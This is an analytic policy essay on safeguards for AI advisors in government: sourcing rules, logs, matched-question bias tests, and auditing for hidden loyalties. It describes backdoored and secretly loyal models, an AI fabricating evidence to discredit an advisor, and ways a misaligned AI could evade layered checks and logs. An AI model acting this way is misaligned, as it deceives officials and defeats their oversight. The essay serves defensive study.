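ODNI's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. The analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, several of which cover ways a memo can be slanted. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternatives, and acknowledge significant contrary information.

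They must also use fixed terms for probability. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, and "likely" means 55–80%. This rule would bar the nuclear memo's wording that major repairs, which have a 45% chance, "cannot be ruled out". But because the ranges meet at their edges, a drafter could still call lower bills (55%) "likely" and major repairs (45%) "unlikely", while a fair drafter could call both a "roughly even chance". Printing the percentages would reduce the room for slant further than the scale does alone.

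ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The note should point to the most original source available in usable form. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, a short passage on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. The statement should identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments and those that corroborate or contradict one another.

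In the Iraq case, readers could have learned from such a statement that the claim about mobile plants rested mostly on one defector whom the Americans could not question. That would have been more useful than a long list of endnotes. However, the statement is the part of the directive that analysts may omit.

In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, the directive also lets an agency issue a report without full sourcing and add the sources within 30 days. If an agency had used this exception for the false report about the Chinese ship, it could have added the endnotes weeks after a boarding.

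Both directives also depend on what the analyst knows, since an analyst can't acknowledge contrary information without having seen it. If an AI advisor has left out the studies that contradict its recommendation, the analyst can follow every rule in good faith and still send the minister a slanted memo.

### What the newer rules require for AI

Directive 203 doesn't mention AI. The first detailed citation rules for AI came in ICS 206-01, an open-source intelligence standard that covers public and commercially available information. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 standard that was not public.

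A guide from Pangea Research says the standard treats AI tools as sources. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Another guide, *ICS 206–01*, lists the tool's name, performance figures, training data origin, and model version and settings. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts could now cite an AI's answers, judgments or scores, along with how the tool produced them.

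Some of these details will be hard to supply, because companies seldom fully disclose what they trained a commercial chatbot on. A model's answer is also harder to check than a study, because the same prompt may produce a different answer later and the vendor may withdraw that version of the model. The saved exchange is therefore the only reliable copy. Directive 206 already requires agencies to keep sources such as chat transcripts for at least a year when a report cites them, a rule ODNI wrote long before analysts had chatbots.

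Even a perfect citation to a chatbot shows only where a statement came from, so the statement still needs support from a document that someone can open.

In January 2025, ODNI added requirements beyond citations in Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. Agencies must also be able to trace AI outputs to their inputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and staff must be able to challenge and reject AI recommendations.

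Most of the directive does not apply, however, to a free public chatbot that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. If an analyst tries out ideas on such a chatbot, its answers could influence a report without triggering the watermark rule. The open-source standard might still require the analyst to cite an answer used as a source, but the analyst could easily leave an idea for how to frame the question uncited.

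The rules are still changing. Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source intelligence, called ICS 206-01 the first of several updates. ODNI has also amended Directive 203 to require annual training and to make its ombuds, who handles complaints about bias and politicisation, more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no newer version of any of these four documents in July 2026. But the list also omits the amendments to Directive 203, so it may omit other changes.

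Directive 505's rules on managing risk rely on a Biden-era memorandum that President Trump replaced in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old memorandum as a burden on AI adoption and announces annual reviews of key guidance. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. The rules on watermarks and tracing are in Directive 505 itself, so replacing the memorandum did not automatically cancel them, though a later review could.

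### Three documents from one answer

AI can recreate the Curveball problem without anyone lying. Suppose a researcher at an energy think tank asks a chatbot what new steam generators would cost. The chatbot answers €400 million, which is far too low. The researcher puts the figure in a paper without mentioning the chatbot and emails the same figure to a friend at the energy ministry, who uses it in a staff note. Months later, the ministry's AI advisor finds both documents and writes in the minister's memo that two separate analyses put the cost at €400 million.

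The minister now has a memo, a think-tank paper and a staff note that agree. Suppose the minister at first thinks the figure is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a typical source would support a correct figure 80% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. Three independent sources would raise the probability that the figure is right to

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98%.

But all three documents repeat one answer, so the probability should be only 80%. Three different models would have produced three answers, even if their errors were correlated.

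Under the rule on citing the most original source, the memo should cite the chatbot's answer instead of the paper. Similarly, under ICS 206-01, if a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data, where it is stored and what anyone has changed. Neither rule helps if the think tank conceals or has forgotten that it used the chatbot.

A reviewer can look for signs of a shared origin, such as the same figure appearing in all three documents with no contract or study cited for it. The quickest check may be to phone each author and ask where the figure came from. If it came from one unchecked chatbot answer, the memo could tell the minister that all three documents rely on that answer.

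Good records would also help after someone finds the mistake. An ODNI technical specification sets out how to record citations so that agencies can see how often reports use a given source. If each saved chatbot answer had its own identifier, an agency could find every report that relied on a bad answer and warn the readers. Similar records could have helped agencies find every judgment based on Curveball's reporting, including those that cited him through another document.

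### Labels on machine-made intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, began using a label that gives more detail than "made with AI". In 2025 its director, Frank Whitworth, described the label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. For each product, software fills in a grid on the label to show which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or sending out the report. Whitworth said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed this information to assess the product and perhaps ask more questions.

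The grid works well when a machine performs entire steps. A commander who sees that software interpreted the image can ask a human analyst to look at it again. A policy memo is harder to label, because an analyst may ask the AI for an outline, rewrite half of it, ask for counterarguments and keep one. The label "AI-assisted" would not distinguish that memo from one that the AI wrote and the analyst approved without reading.

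Breaking Defense reported no evidence on whether the label changed what commanders did. It may not have, since a prominent AI label didn't make the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment any less persuasive. Labels will also become less informative as AI use spreads. If nearly every memo carries one, a minister can't use it to decide which memos need more scrutiny.

A better label would state what remains to be done. On the nuclear memo it might read, "An AI chose the cost studies, and nobody has searched for others," and the minister's staff could then search for them. To write that label, the ministry would need a record of how the memo was drafted.

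Proposals from within the American intelligence community would create part of that record. They would require analysts to mark what the AI contributed and describe their prompts, and agencies to keep audit logs and review them when an AI-derived judgment proved wrong. Keeping the exact prompts would be safer than describing them. In AlgorithmWatch's email test, both requests could fairly be described as "asked for an evidence-based view of AI regulation", yet the model gave opposite answers.

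### Which exchanges count as records

A US agency may have no legal duty to keep the prompts behind a memo. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes a record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. An AI's output probably becomes one if someone saves it in an agency system and uses it for official business.

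Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulates usually don't count as records, and neither does a log of prompts that an employee keeps only to refresh their own memory. An agency has not necessarily "received" an exchange that exists only on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some products also let users turn off logging.

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for options on the nuclear plant, retypes three of the five it suggests, and closes the window. The finished memo is a record. The chat influenced a decision, which is a reason to keep it, but the analyst neither saved nor shared it and could reasonably consider it rough notes. Wilkinson reports that agencies have to decide for themselves what counts as personal convenience, which leaves room for many interpretations. Even if the chat does count as a record, an agency may be able to destroy it early, because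 the National Archives treats some AI records as "intermediary" and lets agencies delete them once the next document in the chain exists.

These rules make sense for storage, because keeping every typo and abandoned question would be expensive and mostly useless. But the first exchanges, which an agency is least likely to keep, may matter most to someone investigating influence, because that is when the model's output helps shape the question and which options get attention.

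Presidents fall under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. House Democrats Raskin and Garcia relied on it in their October 2026 letter about President Trump's use of Grok, arguing that it covers both what Trump and his staff type into chatbots and the chatbots' replies. They asked for an explanation by 11 November of how the White House keeps these exchanges and detects staff who break the rules.

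If they are right, historians may eventually be able to read Grok's responses to the president, which would settle questions that *Time*'s single anonymous source can't. But the Act provides for public release only after a president leaves office, so it wouldn't help an official decide whether to trust the advice now. Until then, it may mainly serve as a deterrent, because people who expect others to read an exchange may think harder about it.

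### What a human in the loop has to do

Many governments rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's work before anyone uses it. AlgorithmWatch points out that skimming a document and approving it technically meets this requirement. It also found that guidance from several European institutions calls for human oversight without specifying what that involves.

AlgorithmWatch asks three questions about such rules. If officials are accountable only for accuracy, who is accountable for a document that is accurate but skewed? Does making AI use visible mean showing the prompts, the outputs, the changes people made, or only that they used AI? What should a reader do after seeing a label? The group argues that a label that only makes readers "aware" isn't a safeguard.

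A stricter rule from Switzerland's centre for AI expertise requires that officials always be able to justify decisions based on generative AI. AlgorithmWatch calls this promising but wants to know how it would work. The rule has a weakness when the AI has also chosen the evidence. The energy minister could convincingly justify extending the plant's life by citing the seven true studies the AI chose for the memo.

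Reviewers' work would be easier to check if they had to record which of the AI's choices they had examined and what they had changed. AlgorithmWatch is considering a similar principle. For the nuclear memo, an entry might read, "Searched for refurbishment overruns, found four studies, added two." A ministry could then notice a reviewer who had approved 50 memos without changing anything, which is more likely to mean that the reviewer has stopped looking than that the AI is excellent.

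The article itself includes a short record of this kind. Michele Loi used generative AI for research, developing arguments and writing, while Oliver Marsh used it only at the end to check for problems and omissions. Marsh had the final say when they disagreed about framing. Readers learn that one author worked mostly without AI and could challenge the other's material, which is more useful than a label saying "written with AI". The note doesn't show which arguments came from a model, so a similar note would not be enough for a decision about a power plant.

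### Logging what the AI left out

None of this reveals much about omissions. A citation can show that a study exists and supports the memo, but not that the drafter chose it fairly. Directive 206 makes omissions harder to detect. Analysts may list further reading, but not solely to show the scope of their research, and ODNI warns against exhaustive source lists. These limits keep reports short and stop analysts from padding them to look thorough, but they also leave readers unable to tell how many studies the drafter rejected.

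A ministry could keep that information in a separate log. For each important memo, the software would save the prompts, the standing instructions, the model's version, the search terms and every document the search returned. It would also mark which documents the memo used. Medical researchers who review the evidence on a treatment already publish a similar record of how many studies they found and why they excluded some.

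Suppose the log for the nuclear memo shows that the search returned 40 cost studies, 20 of which favoured extending the plant's life. The memo used nine, and seven of those favoured extension. If the AI had picked nine at random, it would have chosen seven or more favourable studies about 6% of the time. This proves little by itself, since the favourable studies may have been better. But if three memos in a row showed the same pattern, someone should read the rejected studies, because the chance of random selection producing that pattern three times in a row is about 1 in 4,000.

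Nobody could find this pattern by reviewing one memo at a time. AlgorithmWatch makes the same point about what it calls collective risks. If every office asks similar questions and gets similarly skewed answers, each answer may look fine to its reader, so a safeguard has to compare AI use across officials. A central team with access to the logs could make that comparison, rerun the original search with neutral terms, and give a red team the rejected documents along with the memo.

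The software around the model should write the log, since the model's own account of its choices may be unreliable. Even a complete log would not show a study that the search never returned, or an option that the model could have suggested but didn't. If the search engine ranks sources badly, the AI could choose fairly from a set of 40 documents that is already slanted.

Logging everything might also lead some officials to use AI where it isn't recorded. AlgorithmWatch cites research that officials already use generative AI widely on their own initiative, often without documenting it. An official who fears that a newspaper will publish a half-formed question may ask it on a private phone instead. Restricting routine access to the logs to reviewers and auditors would reduce that incentive, but it would leave the public with less to inspect. Either way, the logs would need strong protection,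 since a foreign intelligence service would learn a great deal from a minister's questions.

Someone also has to read the records. Software could flag lopsided selections and send a few of those, plus some chosen at random, to a person for review. One line in the memo would probably be enough to show the minister what to ask next: "The search found 40 studies, evenly divided. This memo uses nine, seven of them in favour."

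## Who checks the advisor for hidden aims?

A complete log would show which studies an AI used and which it left out, but not whether it would have chosen differently if someone else had stood to gain. Suppose a government's AI drafts 5,000 memos a year about choices between two suppliers, all so close that either recommendation is defensible. A fair model would favour the first supplier about 2,500 times. This one favours it 2,700 times because it has a hidden objective of helping that supplier.

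The tilt changes 200 recommendations a year, but anyone who reviews one of those memos will find it reasonable. A reviewer who read 100 memos chosen at random would see, on average, 54 recommendations for the favoured supplier instead of 50, but a fair model would produce 54 or more about a quarter of the time.

With all 5,000 memos, the reviewer could rule out chance but wouldn't know the cause, because the supplier might have made better offers that year. An office that tests the model directly can ask the same question hundreds of times, changing only who benefits.

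### Three kinds of hidden objective

A broad ideological bias, one of three kinds of hidden objective that IAPS describes, would show up across many subjects. If a model were biased towards the Chinese Communist Party, for example, its memos on trade, human rights and Taiwan might all play down criticism of Beijing. Such a bias is fairly easy to find, but measuring it requires deciding what a neutral answer would be. IAPS warns that government assessments of bias easily become politicised.

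A backdoor affects advice only when its trigger appears. A model could summarise intelligence accurately for years, then understate a threat whenever a report mentioned a certain port. Testers would not see this behaviour if none of their test reports mentioned the port.

A model with a secret loyalty helps one actor whenever it can, without needing a trigger. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, gives the example of a model that is "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the actor it favours. The same model might leave a rival's lower price out of a purchasing memo. IAPS judged that current models could not yet scheme this flexibly for someone else, but might soon be able to.

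### A test with matched questions

A ministry could test whether a model favours its developer by writing 400 short files about renewing a supplier's contract, each with invented prices and performance figures. Each file would have two versions, identical except that one names the model's developer as the supplier and the other names a rival. The model would respond to each version in a new session.

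Suppose the two versions lead to the same recommendation in 340 cases. In the other 60, the model recommends renewal only for its developer 42 times and only for the rival 18 times. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The model's tilt towards its developer is (42 − 18) / 400, or 6 percentage points.

The developer may have a better reputation, so the ministry should give the same files to other companies' models. If those models also favour the developer by 6 points, the test has probably measured reputation. If they show no preference, the ministry has good reason to investigate.

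The comparison should cover what the memos omit as well as what they recommend. A model loyal to its developer could recommend renewal equally often for both suppliers but mention the cost of leaving the contract only when its developer would lose the work. Reviewers who don't know which supplier each memo names could count the missing costs, alternatives and objections. The test files should also resemble the office's real work, because IAPS warns that a scheming model could hide its aims from evaluators.

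The main difficulty is knowing which names and subjects to test. With 20 possible beneficiaries and 50 kinds of decision, an office would have to make 1,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a fair model would produce about 50 false alarms. Repeating those 50 tests with new files would leave two or three, which people could examine. But the office could still miss a loyalty to a beneficiary who isn't on the list.

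### What access auditors need

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows how much that missing name matters. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an older open model from Alibaba to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would help the politician, but only if the user already seemed to hold extreme views. They did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

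Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them in five ways. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user would set it off. When they knew the name, their success rate on the three main models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the method. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also failed to reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones.

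Matched questions did reveal the favouritism when the auditors knew both which politician the model favoured and when it acted on that loyalty. The auditors found loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about that politician and in 4% to 8% of answers about four others. But when the automated agent knew only the name, swapping in other politicians showed no meaningful difference. A ministry would therefore need to guess both who benefits and when the model acts. The models were small and old, and their behaviour was much more blatant than a slanted memo, which might be even harder to recognise.

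Auditors do better with access to a model's training data and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts an earlier experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden goal researchers had planted. The teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only ask questions did not. In Lamerton and Roger's study, an AI monitor could pick out planted examples in the training data, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

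This access doesn't guarantee success either. IAPS says that frontier models are so large that full audits are expensive, and that some planted data can get past filters even when the defender knows what to look for. Still, it concludes that questioning alone is not enough for national security. An office can run matched questions itself, but it needs the developer's cooperation to do more than that.

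### What American contracts require

American purchasing rules require neutral models but give agencies little of this access. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Vendors must supply basic documents about their models, and agencies may request the results of bias tests, including tests with "prompt pairs" on political topics. The prompt pairs resemble matched questions, but the vendor runs the tests.

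The memo tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It encourages but does not require the same rules for national security systems, where advice may matter most. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors in effect evaluate themselves. Until agencies renew their existing contracts, they need to change them only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had contracts. Hickok also notes that an earlier budget office memo required independent evaluation of AI purchases, while the new memo doesn't mention such evaluation for language models.

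The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, has since written its own contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft expressly protected vendors from having to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools in which a language model is an important feature, if they handle government data. Formal rulemaking will follow.

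Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA clause drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, so an agency would know when to repeat its own tests.

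Critics mostly preferred the final clause to the drafts. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the clause still left some room for an official to try to coerce a vendor. The rules focus on ideology, so a model that quietly favoured its developer in contract decisions might pass every political test.

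### The dispute over Grok

Campaigners have used the administration's own rules against Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Axios (2025) reported in August that more than 30 consumer-focused groups had asked the budget office to block its use in government, arguing that it was ideologically biased and lacked safety testing. The following month, GSA (2025) announced a deal to offer Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 per agency.

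A second letter, from Public Citizen (2025), cited Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. According to Tech Policy Press, Kratsios agreed that Grok's antisemitic responses were not truth-seeking or accurate and were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to prevent. The groups wrote again in February 2026, after Grok produced nonconsensual sexualised images of women and apparent minors.

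Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says GSA officials also warned that Grok was overly compliant and open to manipulation before the Pentagon approved it for classified use. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database says that people who reviewed Grok for the government found it more vulnerable than other models to corrupted training data. That weakness could let an outsider plant a hidden objective.

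The government presents the purchase as a way to speed up AI adoption. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, GSA said its mission was to ensure that every AI tool the government deploys meets "the highest standards of security, reliability, and trustworthiness". The administration has kept Grok in use. In July, Public Citizen (2026) filed a records request for the budget office's final decisions and completed reviews on Grok, which it said were not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the budget office reviewed and rejected the complaints or never finished a review.

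Branch, of Public Citizen, argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that agencies already have the authority to suspend Grok, and a duty to do so until they complete a full safety review. Branch rejects the objection that all models have flaws, because other models' flaws don't excuse Grok's. That is a fair answer on sexualised images, but agencies should test every vendor's model for hidden objectives, since a polite and accurate chatbot could also favour its maker.

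Most of the complaints concern offensive or false output, which is easy to notice. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, which came closer to a hidden loyalty. xAI said this was unintended. An agency could check whether anything similar affects Grok's advice by giving it matched files on a launch contract, half naming Musk's company SpaceX and half naming a competitor.

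Branch reports that British regulators, by contrast, opened urgent inquiries after Grok generated the sexualised images. These regulators were not the officials who choose AI tools for ministries. But their inquiries concerned harm to the public and would not reveal whether a chatbot slants its advice to a minister.

### Who should do the testing?

The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that the executive branch has good reasons to check whether AI models favour a foreign state or an AI company. It says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and agencies' own red teams should do this. But it objects that they all answer to the executive, which has no such reason to check whether models favour the president or other senior officials.

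The executive also has great power over AI companies. It awards contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces competition law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. An official may not need to ask for favourable treatment, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Companies also learn which answers the government prefers from the same testing that could reveal a hidden loyalty.

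The foundation cites as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional. In a more recent example, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and GSA removed the company from its contract programmes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). That dispute was about permitted uses, not slanted answers, but it shows what a company can lose by disagreeing with the government. The foundation offers no evidence that any administration has asked for a secretly loyal model.

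It proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive's control, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, or in a new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

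There is also a strong case for testing inside the executive branch. Staff with security clearances can examine the versions of models that run on classified networks and test them with realistic intelligence questions. IAPS argues that companies can't defend themselves alone against foreign intelligence services, and it wants American intelligence agencies to test the companies' security. Agencies can also suspend a suspect model at once under the GSA clause, whereas Congress, the foundation concedes, moves slowly.

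GAO has some relevant experience, since it has reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies in depth. Searching a model's weights for a hidden objective is a different task, though, and GAO would need specialist staff, clearances and the developers' cooperation to do it. An evaluator that answers to Congress would also be overseen by politicians. Its matched questions should therefore cover congressional leaders as well as the president, and it should publish its methods so that people from either party can repeat the unclassified tests.

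The two approaches can work together. Executive agencies could check for loyalty to vendors and foreign states, while the congressional evaluator, given the same access to weights and training data, could check for loyalty to the executive. Without that access, the congressional evaluator would be independent but have only the weakest tools.

The foundation suggests that AI companies might welcome outside testing because they could then truthfully tell an official that nobody could insert a backdoor without detection. Lamerton and Roger's results don't support a promise that strong, but a company could say that auditors would have a real chance of finding a backdoor. That might be enough to discourage a request for one.

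Independent researchers could start checking for hidden aims now, since congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. They could usually only prompt the models, so they would do best to test for bias toward actors they already suspect a model might favour.

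## Would the safeguards hold against a far more capable AI?

Most of the safeguards so far rely on a person to examine evidence and judge whether an AI has slanted it. In experiments, those people faced models somewhat more persuasive than a champion debater. A future AI might be better than any human expert at nearly every office task, including choosing what an official reads.

### The disloyal advisor

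The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), published on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argues that people underestimate this danger in government. Its author describes running tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, a forecast of very fast AI progress. The essay considers AIs that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. It deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the AIs want officials to believe particular falsehoods, they collude with one another, and nobody has taken precautions.

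Its main example is a busy politician whose AI claims that a longtime advisor is secretly undermining them. The politician has learned to listen to this AI, because their state spent $40 million on emergency repairs after they dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill. Over the next month, more evidence against the advisor arrives. The chief of staff mentions that the advisor has hardly been at work and leaves a lot to an AI. According to a think-tank report, the advisor's foreign policy suggestions were consistently bad. Constituents demand action on an issue that the advisor had said to ignore. But the AI fabricated the report, some of the constituents don't exist, and when the politician asks for evidence in the advisor's favour, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

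The politician doesn't have to be gullible for this to work. Suppose they think that one advisor in a hundred is disloyal, and that the AI is 99 times as likely to accuse a disloyal advisor as a loyal one. The accusation alone then raises the probability of disloyalty from 1% to 50%. The chief of staff's remark, the report and the emails look like three separate confirmations. If the AI is the source of all three, they shouldn't raise the probability any further, as with the three documents that repeated one chatbot's cost estimate.

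The politician can't easily check the accusation, unlike the claims that earned the AI its reputation. The AI also sorts and summarises what reaches the politician, so it may leave out a rebuttal or summarise it unfavourably. Someone who lost their job because of the lie could object in person, but the politician would probably still weigh that as one argument against many.

The author also expects officials who question everything their AI tells them to work more slowly than rivals who don't, and to lose to them. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AIs that may be misaligned, similarly warns in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that as AIs improve, it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to them.

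The author claims only that an AI could convince people of slightly crazy things, not of anything at all. The story also relies on a forged report, which a sourcing rule might expose. The author suspects that an AI would more often highlight some true evidence and ignore the rest, but admits to not having a strong justification for this.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the AI may not need a large advantage in persuasion, although its author has since become more doubtful that AI will soon persuade at a superhuman level. One reason for doubt is that evolution may already have made humans good at persuasion, because persuading others has long helped them to reproduce.

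### Governments already live with biased experts

A commenter on the LessWrong essay replied that officials have always taken advice from experts whose aims differ from their own. Technical advisors often exaggerate the threats in their own field, as when admirals argue for more ships, and some have political biases. Democracies have survived these advisors' considerable influence, even though politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. The commenter expected, with low confidence, that AI advisors would cause problems of roughly the same size.

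An official who doubts one expert can ask another with opposite interests. One commenter thought biased AI advice would become far more dangerous than biased human advice if officials could no longer understand the issues even with help from opposed advisors and the simple default choices became catastrophic. For now, an energy minister who can't follow a dispute about reactor safety may still have a safe default, such as keeping the plant shut for six months while others look into it. The commenter also expected developers to limit what their AIs could argue on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

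The commenter thinks the remaining problem is the temptation to defer to an AI on every question of strategy because it is so competent. Protecting officials from persuasion doesn't solve this. If the AI really has better judgment than they do, ignoring it leads to worse decisions, so someone has to build advisors that deserve trust. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already listed "deference to credible AI advisors" among four kinds of argument that developers could make for the safety of advanced AI.

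The essay's author answered that an AI would be an official's executive assistant as well as an advisor, so it would control much of what the official reads. Human experts have also found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and those decision-makers still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. When asked for an example of a catastrophic false belief, the author had no particular one in mind but suggested that many smaller decisions could be catastrophic together. The commenter agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs this capable, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

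Trustworthy advisors would be a better solution than safeguards if anyone could be sure they had them. According to Redwood Research, such an AI must not be scheming, and it must be wise and well-intentioned even on messy questions where people can't check its answers. But Redwood mostly assumes that someone has dealt separately with scheming and with the possibility that the AI behaves differently during tests. A ministry can't assume that, so it would need safeguards at least until it had strong evidence that its advisor was trustworthy.

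### What the disagreement depends on

Much depends on whether officials can still follow the AI's arguments. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, compares a government that can't follow them to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. The draft distinguishes handing over decisions, as this king has done, from handing over trust, which means giving AIs enough power to ruin you if they chose to.

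A commenter on the draft suggested adding "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings. A ministry could check for this by recording what its staff recommended before they saw the AI's advice. If the staff and the AI disagreed on 60 decisions and the minister sided with the AI on 58, the AI is in effect deciding. The AI may have been right all 58 times, but the ministry should check whether it was.

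The two sides also differ on whether AIs would expose one another. The essay's author points out that a second AI would need a reason to reveal the first one's lies and an opportunity to see them. Even if it did reveal a lie, the official might distrust every AI, start relying on just one, or dismiss the lie as an ordinary AI mistake. The author recommends giving AIs with conflicting goals the chance to catch each other's lies. The author also recommends against giving copies of one AI a large shared memory across government, because the copies could use it to coordinate.

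Another proposal, in *Training AI to do alignment research*, is a "parliament of advisors" in which several AIs research and debate a question, then give one combined answer. Developers would train the AIs under slightly different conditions, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so slight differences in training are a weak reason to expect their judgments to be independent. A combined answer could also hide a dissent that an official needs to see.

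The record of human advisors is reassuring partly because governments could usually recover from bad advice. According to the essay, an AI needs to succeed only occasionally, on specific decisions, while people may have to be vigilant all the time. How much that matters depends on whether officials can undo the decision and what happens to an AI after they catch it.

### Four checks on one memo

Suppose a ministry sends each important memo to an opposing AI, a second model, a human red team and finally a senior official, and each of the four catches half of all slanted memos. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

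0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%.

If all four miss the same memos, 50% get through, and the last three checks have added nothing.

Real checks would probably fall somewhere in between, because some slant is harder to spot than the rest. Suppose half of the slanted memos are crude and half are subtle, and each check catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each still catches half overall. But the share that gets through is

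0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33, or 33%.

A capable AI that knew this would write only subtle memos, and 0.9⁴, or 66%, would get through.

| How the four checks fail | Slanted memos that get through |
|---|---|
| Independently | 6% |
| Mostly on subtle memos, which are half of the total | 33% |
| All on the same memos | 50% |
| Mostly on subtle memos, and the AI writes no others | 66% |

A misaligned AI might look for gaps in the checks, so tests on accidental slant could greatly overstate how often the checks would catch deliberate slant.

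An AI could defeat several checks at once if they all depend on something it controls. If it chose the documents in the file, the opposing AI, the second model and the official will see only what it selected unless they search elsewhere. If the reviewers are copies of the same AI, they may share its aim. And if the AI can argue with the red team as well as the minister, the same argument may persuade both.

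Logs seem harder to defeat because separate software writes them, but AI increasingly writes software. The AI Futures Project's draft describes a programmer who lets Claude write most of a program, knowing that it could have inserted security flaws unnoticed. If a ministry lets its AI advisor maintain the logging system, the log loses much of its independence from the advisor.

An AI would have the most trouble getting around checks whose results it can't influence. It can't change an estimate that an engineer wrote down last month, or what a reviewer sees on a visit to the plant. It could still discourage the visit, for example by describing the plant's records as complete, so the ministry should arrange such checks without asking the AI whether they are necessary.

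What the ministry does after catching a slanted memo matters as much as the catch rate. Suppose the four checks fail independently and the AI slants ten memos over a year. If the ministry corrects each one it catches and carries on, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)¹⁰ = 48%.

If the ministry stops using the AI after catching it once, the AI can succeed only on its first attempt, which has a 6% chance of getting through. But slant usually has an innocent cause, and a ministry that dropped an AI after every slanted memo would soon have none left. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend the AI from the subject of the slanted memo and test it with matched questions before using it there again.

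### What protection costs

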